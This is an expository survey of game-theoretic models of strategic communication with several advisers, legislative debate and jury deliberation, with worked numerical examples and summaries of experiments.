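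Suppose the second adviser is an accountant who wants to spend 0.08 less than the minister. The accountant reports 0.40 and the engineer reports 0.50. Choosing the midpoint, 0.45, would reward whichever of them was lying, because the liar prefers it to the honest outcome. The minister needs an action that is worse than the honest outcome for whichever adviser lied. At a state of 0.40, the engineer prefers anything between 0.40 and 0.56 to the honest outcome. At a state of 0.50, the accountant prefers anything between 0.34 and 0.50. An action of 0.30 is outside both ranges, so neither adviser gains by lying if the minister responds to these two reports with 0.30. Wolitzky calls this kind of response "shooting the senders".

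*Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that full revelation is possible exactly when the minister has such an action for every pair of conflicting reports. If the advisers are biased in opposite directions on a scale from 0 to 1, Battaglini's calculations imply that full revelation requires the sizes of their biases to add up to no more than 1/2. If each bias were 0.3 and the reports were close to 0.5, the minister would need an action off the scale, below about −0.1 or above about 1.1.

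Even when a suitable action exists, the minister must want to take it, because he can't commit to a punishment. On hearing 0.40 and 0.50, he must therefore believe that the state is 0.30. The definition of equilibrium allows this belief because honest advisers with perfect knowledge never disagree, so Bayes' rule doesn't restrict what he concludes if they do. Battaglini considers such beliefs implausible and rules them out by supposing that each adviser has a small chance of unknowingly seeing a random number instead of the state. Honest advisers then sometimes disagree by accident. If the random number has the same distribution as the state, the minister's best guess is close to the midpoint of the reports, and the engineer can push it up by exaggerating. Battaglini proves that with one dimension and any small chance of error, the advisers can't both report what they saw in equilibrium.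 If both biases are large enough, no other form of full revelation survives either.

The rule of believing the lower figure fails the same test. The engineer's figure matters only when it is the lower one, so adding a little to it helps her if the contractor has erred upwards and does her no harm if he hasn't. The two could also agree beforehand to add 0.08 each, which would suit them both.

However, Attila Ambrus and Shih En Lu showed in 2014 that if the range of possible states is large enough, equilibria can come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the advisers' errors shrink.

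### Partial knowledge and the order of speaking

Political scientists took up the two-adviser problem to explain how legislatures learn from their committees. In Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel's 1989 model, two committee members with opposed preferences know how a policy will turn out, and the legislature doesn't. Gilligan and Krehbiel found an equilibrium in which the legislature learns only part of what the members know. Battaglini points out that they did not prove full revelation impossible, and that it can occur in a slightly more general version of their model.

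In David Austen-Smith's 1993 model, each adviser sees only a sample of evidence about the state, rather than the state itself. Battaglini considers this assumption more realistic but harder to analyse. A second adviser can be valuable even if both are honest, because she has evidence the first lacks, but her presence also changes the first adviser's incentives.

In a small example, the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each adviser sees one signal, which is "high" with a probability equal to the state. A minister who hears from one honest adviser chooses 1/3 after a low signal and 2/3 after a high one. An adviser with a low signal would like 1/3 plus her bias, so she tells the truth if the bias is at most 1/6. With two honest advisers, the minister chooses 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on how many signals are high. A lie now moves the action by only 1/4, so it is less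 likely to overshoot what the liar wants, and each adviser tells the truth only if her bias is at most 1/8. If both advisers have a bias of 0.15, the minister can get the truth from either one alone but not from both. Two honest reports would cut his expected squared error from 0.056 to 0.042.

The order of speaking also matters. *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two fully informed experts in turn, with the second hearing what the first has said, and shows that full revelation is then impossible. For example, suppose the engineer and the contractor are biased the same way. If the engineer speaks first and says 0.48 when the state is 0.40, the contractor has no reason to correct her.

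With opposed biases, the accountant does have a reason to object, but the engineer can plan for his objection. Suppose the minister takes 0.16 off the engineer's figure whenever the accountant objects. When the state is 0.40, the accountant wants 0.32, so he is indifferent between accepting an honest 0.40 and reducing it to 0.24. If the engineer claims slightly more than 0.40, he objects and she ends up far below what she wants. But if she claims 0.64, the accountant objects, the minister takes off 0.16, and she gets her ideal of 0.48.

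Krishna and Morgan conclude that consulting two experts in turn never helps if they are biased the same way and always helps if they are biased in opposite ways. With opposite biases, a further round for rebuttal can even produce full revelation. These results apply when the decision-maker keeps the power to decide. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, where the principal delegates to the experts, a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first, and the principal prefers equal biases to opposite ones.

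### Asking each adviser a different question

All these advisers report on a single number. Battaglini's main result concerns decisions with at least two parts, where the decision-maker can use one adviser's answer to limit what the other can gain by lying.

Suppose the minister must set spending on flood barriers and on pumps, and the right amounts are 10 million and 6 million. Both advisers know these amounts. The engineer wants to spend 1 million more on each. A barrier manufacturer wants to spend 1 million more on barriers and agrees with the minister about pumps. The minister asks the engineer only how much to spend on barriers, and the manufacturer only what the total should be. He then subtracts the engineer's figure from the manufacturer's to get the amount for pumps.

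The minister can ask the engineer what barriers need, even though she wants bigger ones, because the manufacturer's answer has fixed the total at 16. The engineer can only move money from one item to the other, and she has no reason to do that because she wants the same increase in both. If she said 11, the minister would spend 11 on barriers and 5 on pumps, and the distance from her ideal of 11 and 7 would rise from 1.41 to 2. The engineer's answer fixes spending on barriers, so the manufacturer's answer affects only pumps, about which he and the minister agree. If he said 17, the minister would spend 10 and 7, and the distance from his ideal of 11 and 6 would rise from 1 to 1.41.

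In general, the decision-maker asks each adviser how far the state extends in the direction of the *other* adviser's bias. Each answer moves the decision only at right angles to the speaker's own bias, and along that line the speaker most prefers the decision-maker's ideal point. In the published version, Battaglini (2002) states that full revelation is possible for almost any pair of biases, even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. The exception is when the two biases lie along the same line. If the manufacturer also wanted equally more of both items, or equally less, the minister would have nobody to ask about the total.

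This equilibrium needs no punishment, because the two answers can't contradict each other. Any total and any figure for barriers together describe a possible state, so an occasional mistake doesn't change how the minister responds. With quadratic payoffs, the advisers can't usefully collude. Both would prefer 11 and 6.5 to the honest outcome, and they could get it if the engineer said 11 and the manufacturer gave a total of 17.5. But if the engineer expected him to say 17.5, she would do better to say 10.75, and he would then want to lower his figure. These adjustments would stop only when both told the truth.

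It matters that the advisers answer separately. If the manufacturer hears the engineer's answer first, he will choose his total so that pumps get 6 million, whatever she has said about barriers. Knowing this, she says 11 million for barriers. He then gives a total of 17 million, and the minister spends 11 million on barriers and 6 million on pumps. Both advisers are better off than if they had been honest. Battaglini shows that, with quadratic payoffs, full revelation is still possible when the advisers are consulted in turn if their biases are at right angles.

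Large biases are harmless only if the minister is also right about their directions. Suppose the engineer wants 1.2 million more on barriers and 1 million more on pumps, but the minister still assumes that the two amounts are equal. If the advisers know his rule, he will spend 10.2 million on barriers. If she instead wants 12 million and 10 million more, he will spend 12 million.

Battaglini uses the result to explain a puzzle about the US Congress. Krehbiel had argued that a committee is less informative the further its preferences are from the chamber's, yet he found that about a third of committees had a statistically significant ideological bias. When issues have several dimensions, a chamber can learn from committees with extreme preferences if their biases point in different directions. A better test of the theory would therefore look at how experts' biases are related, as well as how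 large they are.

His other example fits less well. When the House of Representatives debated the Clean Air Act in 1977, supporters of tighter rules presented evidence on health and the environment, while opponents talked almost entirely about the economy and jobs in the car industry. As Austen-Smith had noticed, the two sides addressed different issues, but each spoke about the issue it cared most about. A decision-maker following Battaglini's method would have asked each side about the other side's issue.

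### Limits on what is possible

Battaglini's method assumes that spending can take any value, including a negative one. Ambrus and Takahashi consider a policymaker who has to divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education, a right-wing analyst wants more for the military, and neither is biased about healthcare. Under Battaglini's method, the policymaker would ask the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education. If the correct shares are 60 per cent for education and 30 per cent for the military, the right-wing analyst could answer 80 per cent. Added to the left-wing analyst's honest answer of 30 per cent, that exceeds the budget, so the policymaker needs a way to respond to contradictory answers.

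In this example he has one, because he can believe that healthcare should get everything, which neither analyst would ever prefer to the right division. Full revelation is therefore possible even with very large biases, but it again depends on punishment and on a belief that is hard to justify. Ambrus and Takahashi show that when the set of states is bounded and the biases are very large, full revelation requires such a punishment, so some possible state must be the lowest in the direction of both biases. A set with corners may contain such a state, but a disc does only if the biases point in exactly the same direction. If the states fill a disc of radius 1 and the biases point in different directions, full revelation requires that neither bias be longer than 1.

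They then require continuity, meaning that if the advisers' observations are both close to the true state, the action must be close to the one that would follow if both had observed that state exactly. In a two-dimensional set of states with a smooth boundary, this rules out full revelation for any two biases that point in different directions, even small ones. Near the boundary, full revelation would require the decision-maker to respond to two almost identical reports with an action far from both.

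The same requirement allows partial revelation. For cases with at least two dimensions and biases that are not exactly opposed, Ambrus and Takahashi construct an equilibrium that is better for the decision-maker than babbling and remains an equilibrium however large the biases are. By contrast, a single adviser with a large enough bias reveals nothing in the Crawford–Sobel model. Wolitzky considers partial revelation the more realistic outcome with several advisers and notes that there seems to be little work on it.

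### Experiments with two advisers

In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's equilibrium on 249 students at New York University. The state was a pair of points, one on each of two circles, measured in whole degrees, so there were 129,600 equally likely states. Circles have no edges, so no pair of recommendations could imply an impossible state. Two advisers saw both points, and each recommended a position on both circles. The decision-maker, who knew the advisers' biases, saw the recommendations and chose a position on each circle. Everybody earned $20 if the choice matched their own ideal, minus $8 for every 45 degrees of distance from it, with a minimum of $5.

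In the three main treatments, the biases were about the same size and always at right angles to each other. Only their direction relative to the two circles changed. The last column below gives the accuracy of decisions in the final five rounds, where 0 per cent corresponds to babbling and 100 per cent to full revelation.

| First adviser's bias (circle 1, circle 2) | Second adviser's bias (circle 1, circle 2) | Accuracy |
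|---|---|---|
| 0°, 60° | 60°, 0° | 77% |
| −30°, 50° | 50°, 30° | 56% |
| −45°, 45° | 45°, 45° | 39% |

In the first treatment, each adviser was unbiased on one circle, so the decision-maker only had to follow the unbiased adviser on each. Decision-makers found the exact state in 58 of 240 choices, compared with 1 of 665 in the other two treatments combined.

Full revelation was equally possible in all three treatments, but in the last two it required comparing the advice on the two circles. For example, if the state in the third treatment is 100° on the first circle and 200° on the second, and both advisers recommend their own ideals, the first recommends 55° and 245° and the second recommends 145° and 245°. They agree on the second circle, but their advice there is 45° too high. The 90° gap between their recommendations on the first circle is their total exaggeration, and subtracting half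 of it from 245° gives the correct 200°.

The advisers mostly exaggerated in the direction of their own bias, so decision-makers could have inferred the information from the recommendations. They ignored it and treated each circle as a separate problem. When the advisers exaggerated in opposite directions, decision-makers averaged the recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased adviser. When both exaggerated in the same direction, decision-makers commonly took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount. Vespa and Wilson estimate that noise in the advisers' recommendations explains at most half of the lost accuracy. They suggest that whoever frames a debate should try to divide it into issues on which one of the advisers is unbiased.

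They also describe a 2015 experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang that bears on the problem of bounded sets. In a design like the first treatment, the advisers' behaviour was consistent with full revelation. They revealed significantly less when they could send reports that together implied an impossible state, as Ambrus and Takahashi's argument would suggest.

### Many advisers who can't check one another

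All the methods for full revelation described so far rely on advisers who know the same facts. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) instead studies advisers who each hold a separate piece of the information, where no report can help verify another. All the advisers are biased towards accepting a project. A mediator collects their reports and recommends acceptance or rejection, following a rule fixed in advance.

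In one example, two advisers each hold a piece of evidence worth −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decision-maker gets the sum of the two if he accepts the project and nothing if he rejects it. Each adviser gets the sum plus 3 if he accepts, so both always want him to accept. A single adviser who held both pieces would be useless to him because she would always recommend acceptance. When the evidence is divided, a mediator who receives the advisers' reports can recommend rejection if the reported sum is negative, acceptance if it is zero, and acceptance only one time in three if it is positive.

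An adviser who holds −1 then gains nothing on average by reporting 0 instead. If the other adviser holds 0, the false report turns a rejection into an acceptance worth 2 to her. If the other holds 1, it cuts the chance of an acceptance worth 3 to her from certainty to one in three, an expected loss of 2. The two cases are equally likely, so she is willing to tell the truth. The decision-maker gets 0.15 on average, compared with nothing if he had no advice and 0.44 if he knew both advisers' information.

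With very many advisers, the best rule is to accept when the reported total is moderately high and reject when it is low or extremely high. An extremely high total is rare if everyone is honest but much more likely if somebody has exaggerated, so rejecting it deters lies and loses little on average. Best and colleagues contrast this with earlier models in which every extra person brings new evidence. In those models, a small part of a large enough group has sufficient evidence to identify the state, and the conflict of interest stops mattering. In Best and colleagues' model, the total amount of information stays the same as the group grows, and the decision-maker never gets all of it.

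## Speeches before a proposal is chosen: Austen-Smith's models of legislative debate

The advisers discussed so far speak to someone who can then choose any action. In most legislatures, though, one member or committee writes a bill, and the rest decide whether to pass it or keep the existing law. A speech can change what the bill contains if it comes early enough, but after that it can change only the votes. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet thought the early speeches mattered most. Austen-Smith and Feddersen note that he believed assemblies had to deliberate partly to work out a coherent agenda to vote on.

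In most of the models in this section, people with private information speak first. A proposer then listens and writes a bill, and everyone votes between the bill and the status quo without being bound by what they said earlier. A speaker therefore has to consider how the proposer will react, and the proposer has to consider what the voters will accept.

In *Asymmetric Information and the Coherence of Legislation*, Austen-Smith and Riker (1987) studied legislators who could share private information in a debate before the agenda was set. They found that in equilibrium at least some legislators have a reason to conceal what they know, and that the final decision may reflect only a minority's interests. For example, one of three members may know that a new dam will flood the other two members' districts. If she wants the dam and they expect to benefit from it, she will keep quiet and they will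 vote for it.

In a correction with the same title, Austen-Smith and Riker (1990) reported that the 1987 paper's formal analysis and statement of results were both wrong. Legislators can still conceal information in this way, as the dam example shows, but the 1987 paper is not a reliable guide to which of them will.

### A lobbyist with two audiences

Austen-Smith (1992), in *Information and Influence*, models how talk can change both a proposal and the vote on it. The speaker is a lobbyist with no vote, so the model describes a hearing rather than a deliberating committee. A committee proposes a policy, b, and the House accepts it or keeps the status quo. The result of the policy is b − t, where t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, b could be spending on flood barriers and t the amount needed. The House wants spending to equal the need, the committee wants somewhat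 more, and the lobbyist may want more or less. Everyone knows these preferences.

The lobbyist can find out the need at a price that only she knows. She can then speak to the committee before it makes its proposal, or to the House before it votes. The House sees whether she spoke to the committee but doesn't hear what she said. She can give hard evidence that she did the research, perhaps by showing her accounts, but she can't prove that she did none. Her listeners can't check what she found, so what she says about it is cheap talk.

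In one of Austen-Smith's examples, the committee wants to spend 0.05 more than the need, the lobbyist wants to spend 0.3 more, and current spending is 0.3. The price of research is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lobbyist pays it only if it is below about 0.08.

| What the lobbyist knows | Whom she speaks to | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | nobody | 0.54 | the House accepts |
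| the need is below 0.12 | the House | 0.54 | the House rejects, and spending stays at 0.3 |
| the need is between 0.12 and 0.33 | nobody | 0.54 | the House accepts |
| the need is above 0.33 | the committee | 0.71 | the House accepts |

If she speaks to the committee, it learns that the need is above 0.33, and so about 0.66 on average, and adds its own 0.05. If she doesn't, it assumes that she probably did no research and proposes 0.54, roughly what it would have proposed without her. When the need is very low, even she thinks 0.54 is too much. She tells the House so, and the House believes her because it would want even less than she does.

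Austen-Smith calls talk *informative* if it changes what the listener believes and *influential* if it changes what the listener does. The committee can adjust its proposal by any amount, so informative talk nearly always has some influence on it. The exception is when the committee expects the need to be at or slightly below current spending whatever the speaker says. The committee would then like to spend more but the House would not, so the committee leaves spending unchanged.

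The House can only accept or reject, so what it learns often doesn't change its decision. In another example, current spending is 0.8, the committee proposes 0.71, and the lobbyist prefers 0.8 whenever the need is above 0.25. If she told the House she preferred 0.8, it would expect a need of about 0.63. But 0.71 is closer to that than 0.8 is, so the House would accept the proposal anyway.

A lobbyist who cannot influence the proposal may still influence the vote. Suppose current spending is 0.45, the committee wants to spend 0.4 more than the need, and the lobbyist wants to spend 0.15 less than the need. Their preferences are too far apart for her to influence what the committee proposes. With an expected need of 0.5, the committee would like to spend 0.9, but the House would accept at most 0.55, so the committee proposes 0.55. If the lobbyist learns that the need is below 0.65, she prefers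 current spending and tells the House that the need is below 0.65. The House then expects a need of 0.325 and rejects the proposal.

She can still influence the proposal when her preferences are much further from the committee's than the Crawford–Sobel model would allow. In that model, an adviser's talk conveys no information once the gap between the adviser's and the decision-maker's preferences reaches 1/4. Here the limit is 1/2, and in the first example she influences the proposal with a gap of exactly 1/4. Some gaps below 1/2 also prevent influence when the status quo is close to what the committee might want.

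The difference comes from the committee's doubt about whether the lobbyist knows anything. If it knew that she was informed, her failure to claim a high need would reveal a low one, and the committee would cut its proposal sharply. Because she might be ignorant, she can stay silent without revealing a low need. Once the gap reaches 1/2, even a lobbyist who finds that nothing is needed wants at least as much as the committee would propose without her, so she no longer wants to stay silent. Austen-Smith was surprised that doubt about the lobbyist's knowledge could increase her influence over the agenda. But she seldom has knowledge to use, since in the first example she does the research only about 8 per cent of the time.

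### Whether a speech is credible

Austen-Smith also modelled debate among legislators in two papers published in 1990. In one, legislators talk freely before they set the agenda, but under a fairly weak and plausible test of credibility, they have little opportunity to inform one another. How much a speech changes what legislators expect a bill to do depends on how they interpret the speech, and equilibrium alone puts few limits on their interpretation.

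Joseph Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) introduced a well-known credibility test. Farrell assumes that the speaker and the listener share a language, so the listener understands even an unexpected claim and only has to decide whether to believe it. Roughly, the listener should believe the claim if the speaker would gain from being believed exactly when it is true. An equilibrium fails the test if a speaker could upset it by making such a claim.

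This test is demanding. When the Crawford–Sobel adviser has a bias of 1/4, the only equilibrium is babbling, and the decision-maker always chooses 1/2. If the adviser unexpectedly says that the state is above 1/3 and the decision-maker believes her, he will choose 2/3. She prefers 2/3 to 1/2 when her ideal action is above 7/12, which is exactly when the state is above 1/3. Her claim is therefore credible, so the only equilibrium fails the test. Farrell showed that some games have no equilibrium that passes.

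The claim works only if the decision-maker doesn't expect it. If he expected it whenever it was true, he would take its absence to mean the state was below 1/3 and choose 1/6. An adviser who saw a state of 0.3 would want an action of 0.55, so she would make the claim falsely to get 2/3 instead of 1/6. In the first example, Austen-Smith's lobbyist has the same gap of 1/4 and can keep making almost the same claim, because her silence might mean only that she did no research.

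Farrell's test therefore seems reasonable for a single unexpected speech, but less so for a legislature whose members hear similar speeches every week and learn what it means when a colleague doesn't give one. The strength of a pessimistic conclusion about debate depends on how plausible its assumption is about the way the audience interprets speeches.

### Talking before a deal

Legislators also make speeches about what it would take to win their votes. One version of the US Senate's 2010 health care bill gave Nebraska $100 million for Medicaid and restricted insurance coverage of abortion in order to win the vote of Ben Nelson, a senator from the state. Chen and Eraslan (2014) use this example in *Rhetoric in legislative bargaining with asymmetric information* to introduce a model of such demands. In the model, a chair hears from two other legislators and then proposes a policy and a division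 of money, which needs one of their votes to pass. Either legislator can threaten to vote no, but the threat isn't binding.

In this model, everyone knows what the policy would do and which policy each legislator likes best. The chair doesn't know how much each of the other two cares about policy compared with money for his district. She can learn about their values from what they say, and this can change the bill without changing anybody's opinion of its merits.

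A legislator's payoff is the money he receives minus θ times the squared distance between the policy and his ideal. Only he knows his θ. Suppose first that the chair faces a single legislator, who can veto the bill. The current policy is 0, the legislator's ideal is −0.2 and the chair's is −1. The chair has 1 unit of money to divide, and her θ is known to be 1. The legislator's θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/4 and 4.

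In one equilibrium, he in effect says "compromise" if his θ is at most 1 and "fight" otherwise. After "compromise", the chair proposes a policy of −0.6 and gives him 0.12, just enough for a legislator with a θ of 1 to accept. After "fight", she proposes −0.4 and keeps all the money. He accepts, because −0.4 is no further from his ideal than the current policy is. Her payoff is 0.72 after "compromise" and 0.64 after "fight". He says "compromise" one time in five, so her average payoff is 0.656.

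The legislator can't tell the chair anything more precise than this. If he could get two different deals by making different claims about θ, the chair would make each deal just good enough for the most demanding legislator she expected to accept it. A legislator who cared less about policy would then pretend to care more to get better terms. He can send only these two messages however close his ideal is to the chair's, whereas an adviser in the Crawford–Sobel model can say more as her preferences get closer to the decision-maker's.

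Now suppose a second legislator has an ideal of 0.5. He dislikes any policy below 0, so he is worse off than under the status quo if the chair passes a bill without paying him. Whatever his θ, he wants to send the message most likely to get him included in a deal, so the chair learns nothing from his messages. Chen and Eraslan prove that at most one of the two legislators can be informative, and that the one more distant from the chair cannot be if she can move policy further with the closer one's support without paying him. Their proof covers equilibria in which the values of θ that lead to the same message form an unbroken range, and in which the chair ignores what a legislator says if she isn't going to pay him.

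Adding a second legislator can leave the chair worse off, even though it gives her another possible vote. Suppose his ideal policy is −0.1 and his θ is between 0.25 and 0.8. If the first legislator said "fight", the chair would pay the second one 0.192 and move policy to −0.6. This would make the first legislator worse off than the status quo, so he would no longer admit that he intends to fight. The chair then learns nothing from either of them, always makes the deal with the second legislator, and gets 0.648 instead of 0.656.

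The loss is small, and it depends on which equilibrium she would otherwise have been in. If the first legislator had been babbling, she would have got only 0.64 with him alone, and adding the second legislator would have helped her. Still, the result differs from Krishna and Morgan's model, where adding a second expert never makes the decision-maker worse off. Their experts know the same facts, whereas each legislator here knows only his own θ.

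### Information that leaves voters worse off

*The downsides of information transmission and voting* (Schnakenberg 2017) studies an expert who knows what a proposal will do and talks to the voters before they decide on it. The proposal is already fixed, so her talk can affect only the vote. She may persuade them to vote her way even though all or most of them would have been better off, on average, had she told them nothing. *Expert advice to a voting body*, also by Schnakenberg, shows that an expert can lower every voter's expected payoff under a broad class of voting rules.

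This can happen even when voters understand exactly what the expert is doing. Suppose there are three voters, and a proposal would lower one voter's payoff by 3 and raise each of the other two voters' payoffs by 1. Each voter is equally likely to be the loser, and only the expert knows who it is. Without her information, each voter expects to lose 1/3 if the proposal passes, so all three vote no. The expert, who wants the proposal to pass, names the loser, and the other two vote yes. The proposal then always passes, and each voter's expected payoff falls from 0 to −1/3. The expert has no reason to lie, because two voters will vote yes whichever name she gives.

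The voters' interests conflicted from the start, but they agreed on policy until they learned the facts, because none of them knew which side they were on. Shared information can therefore create a disagreement about policy as well as remove one. All three voters would want to commit beforehand to ignoring the expert if they could.

Schnakenberg considers three remedies: allowing the expert only to endorse or oppose the proposal, encouraging competition between experts, and making voters consider one dimension of policy at a time. None of them completely prevents the expert from persuading voters in ways that leave them worse off. The first remedy works best, because it avoids the worst manipulation and still lets her convey useful information. Under it, the expert in the three-voter example would always endorse the proposal, so the voters would learn nothing and reject it. A rival expert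 who opposed the proposal might not help them, because what the first expert said was true.

Considering one issue at a time can also leave people worse off. In Chen and Eraslan's model, legislators privately know how they would trade policy against money. If they voted on the two separately, this knowledge would be useless to the chair. In the example with a single legislator, the chair would have to settle for a policy of −0.4 every time, even when he would have accepted a deal that left both of them better off.

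## Talking before a vote when everyone's bias is known

Jurors hold the evidence themselves and choose between two fixed verdicts by voting. Talking before the vote can help them only if voting without talking would leave some of their evidence unused.

### Voting in silence

Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785 concerns voting without discussion. It assumes that one of two alternatives is better, and that each voter independently picks it with the same probability, above one half. Under these assumptions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

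The Condorcet jury theorem assumes that people vote for whatever their own evidence favours, which game theorists call sincere or naive voting. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that sincere voting by everybody need not be an equilibrium, even when everyone wants the better alternative.

The reason is that a vote matters only when it is pivotal. *The Art of Two-Round Voting* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a community that wants strict rules against an epidemic only if the risk is high. Each voter gets an alarming signal with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.6 if it is low. Suppose there are three voters, and the two levels of risk are equally likely. A voter with an alarming signal puts the probability of high risk at 0.6, so a sincere vote would favour the rules. But if the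 other two vote on their signals, her vote matters only when one of them has had an alarming signal and the other a reassuring one. Reassuring signals are four times as common when the risk is low, so the probability of high risk is then only 0.36, and she should vote against the rules.

### Why unanimity can convict more innocent people

Pivotal reasoning can lead jurors to vote against their own evidence, especially when a jury must be unanimous to convict. *Elections, information aggregation, and strategic voting* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1999) describes three jurors whose signals are each right 80 per cent of the time, and who all want to convict if guilt is at least 70 per cent likely. A juror with an innocent signal can change the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. If those two simply follow their signals, both must have guilty ones. Two guilty signals and one innocent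 one make guilt 80 per cent likely, so she votes to convict.

The jurors can't all follow this reasoning and always vote to convict, because their votes would then carry no information. In the equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer studied in their 1998 paper, *Convicting the Innocent*, jurors with guilty signals always vote to convict, and those with innocent signals sometimes do. In their example, 12 jurors again have signals that are 80 per cent accurate, and they want to be 90 per cent sure of guilt before convicting. Those with innocent signals then vote to convict about 58 per cent of the time.

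| Votes needed to convict | How jurors vote | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | naively | about 1 in 244 million | 93% |
| 12 | strategically | 0.7% | 65% |
| 7 | strategically | 0.4% | 2% |

With strategic jurors, unanimity produces more wrongful convictions and more wrongful acquittals than a simple majority. Enlarging the jury doesn't help, since the chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises towards 0.8 per cent as the number of jurors grows. The safest rule for an innocent defendant is to let a single vote convict. If nobody else ever votes to convict, each juror's vote decides the case and she learns nothing from the other votes. A guilty signal makes her only 80 per cent sure of guilt, which is less than she needs to convict, so she acquits too and the jury never convicts anyone.

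*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* reports that laboratory subjects do often vote to convict against their own evidence when the verdict must be unanimous. But Feddersen warned in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007) that the model is "not a claim about how people actually reason" and doesn't by itself justify abolishing unanimous verdicts.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) added two features of real trials that the model had left out. One is the mistrial. If acquittal must also be unanimous and a split jury means a new trial, a vote can be pivotal when all the others vote to acquit as well as when they all vote to convict, so a juror can no longer infer from being pivotal that the defendant is probably guilty. Coughlan found that naive voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and that unanimity does better than any other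 rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer accepted this but pointed out that retrials waste evidence. A single jury with as many members as the retrial system would be expected to use in total would make fewer errors of both kinds by majority vote.

The other missing feature was talk.

### Coughlan's straw poll

Coughlan models deliberation as cheap talk through a *straw poll*, a non-binding vote before the real one. Each juror secretly answers "guilty" or "innocent", everyone sees the totals, and then they vote on the verdict.

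The poll solves the problem if the jurors have the same *ordinal preferences*, meaning that they would all prefer the same verdict whatever the combined evidence was. They can still disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. With three signals that are each 80 per cent accurate, guilt is 98 per cent likely if all three point to it, 80 per cent if two do, 20 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if none does. A juror who needs to be 60 per cent sure of guilt to convict and another who needs to be 75 per cent sure both want a conviction after two or more guilty signals. Neither has a reason to lie in the poll, since a lie could only lead the jury away from the verdict they both want. After an honest poll they all vote the same way, so the voting rule makes no difference.

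A juror who convicts only at 90 per cent needs all three signals to point to guilt, and the jurors then no longer all report their signals honestly in the poll. Coughlan showed that when jurors have different ordinal preferences and everyone knows it, full revelation fails under every voting rule. Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement give the exceptions in *Consistency and Communication in Committees*. Honest polling followed by sincere voting is an equilibrium only if the jurors would always agree, or if enough of them to decide the verdict would vote the same way regardless of the evidence.

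### The less cautious juror's lie

Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example of a three-person jury shows how honesty fails. Two cautious jurors need three guilty signals to convict, and the third needs just one. Suppose conviction must be unanimous and everyone expects honest answers in the poll. The cautious jurors will then vote to convict only after three "guilty" answers.

The third juror has an innocent signal and is deciding how to answer.

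| Signals of the two cautious jurors | Verdict if he answers "innocent" | Verdict if he answers "guilty" | Verdict he wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| both guilty | acquittal | conviction | conviction |
| one of each | acquittal | acquittal | conviction |
| both innocent | acquittal | acquittal | acquittal |

His answer changes the verdict only when both of the others have guilty signals, and in that case he wants a conviction. So he answers "guilty" whatever he has seen, and the others learn nothing from him.

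The cautious jurors can still be honest with each other, but they have to guess the third juror's signal. If both of theirs point to guilt, his probably does too, and with the payoffs that Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume, they vote to convict. When signals are 80 per cent accurate, 8 per cent of trials end in a conviction that the cautious jurors would have blocked had they known his signal. In those trials they think guilt is 94 per cent likely, while the third juror, who needs the least evidence to convict, knows all three signals and puts it at 80 per cent. If all three had shared their signals honestly, they would have disagreed only about how much evidence is enough, but because they know they differ on that, the third juror has a reason to hide his signal.

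Majority rule doesn't restore honesty, because the two cautious jurors are a majority and the jury still convicts only after three "guilty" answers. The third juror's answer therefore still matters only when the other two answers are "guilty".

If one juror is cautious and the other two are less so, the voting rule determines who lies. Under majority rule, the less cautious pair convict on a single "guilty" answer. The cautious juror's answer matters only if both the others have innocent signals, so she hides a guilty signal to prevent a conviction based on one guilty signal out of three. Under unanimity, she can block any conviction and has no need to lie, but the other two exaggerate to persuade her.

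A small difference in bias is enough to cause this. In the Crawford–Sobel model, a slightly biased adviser may tell the truth if the smallest available lie would move the action too far. A juror doesn't face that risk when there are only two verdicts and two possible signals. Falsely reporting a "guilty" signal changes the verdict only if the evidence is one signal short of what the deciding jurors require, and any juror who requires less than they do already wants a conviction in that case.

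The argument assumes that the jurors know one another's biases, and uncertainty about those biases can make honesty possible under majority rule. People may also be more honest than the theory predicts. Le Quement and Marcin (2020) found this in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, which studied laboratory committees whose members had publicly known differences.

### Talk among people with similar biases

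Coughlan's result rules out full revelation, but members can still reveal some information. In *Subgroup deliberation and voting*, Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran study committees that contain two known types of member and must be unanimous to act. They compare silent voting with an open straw poll and with separate meetings in which members talk only to others of their own type, as parties do before a parliamentary vote.

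Suppose a drug is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and recalling it requires the votes of all eight officials. Each official has a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time. Five would recall the drug if the probability of danger were at least 5 per cent, and the other three only if it were at least 75 per cent. The kinds of equilibrium that Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran consider give the following results.

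| How they talk | Safe drugs recalled | Dangerous drugs left on sale |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 1.3% | 47% |
| open straw poll | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| separate meetings | 7.0% | 10.4% |

When nobody talks, the five always vote for a recall, and the three behave like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors. In the open poll, the three tell the truth, since their votes can block any recall they don't want. The five all answer "dangerous" whatever they have seen, so everyone ignores their answers. The officials recall the drug if at least two of the three have alarming signals.

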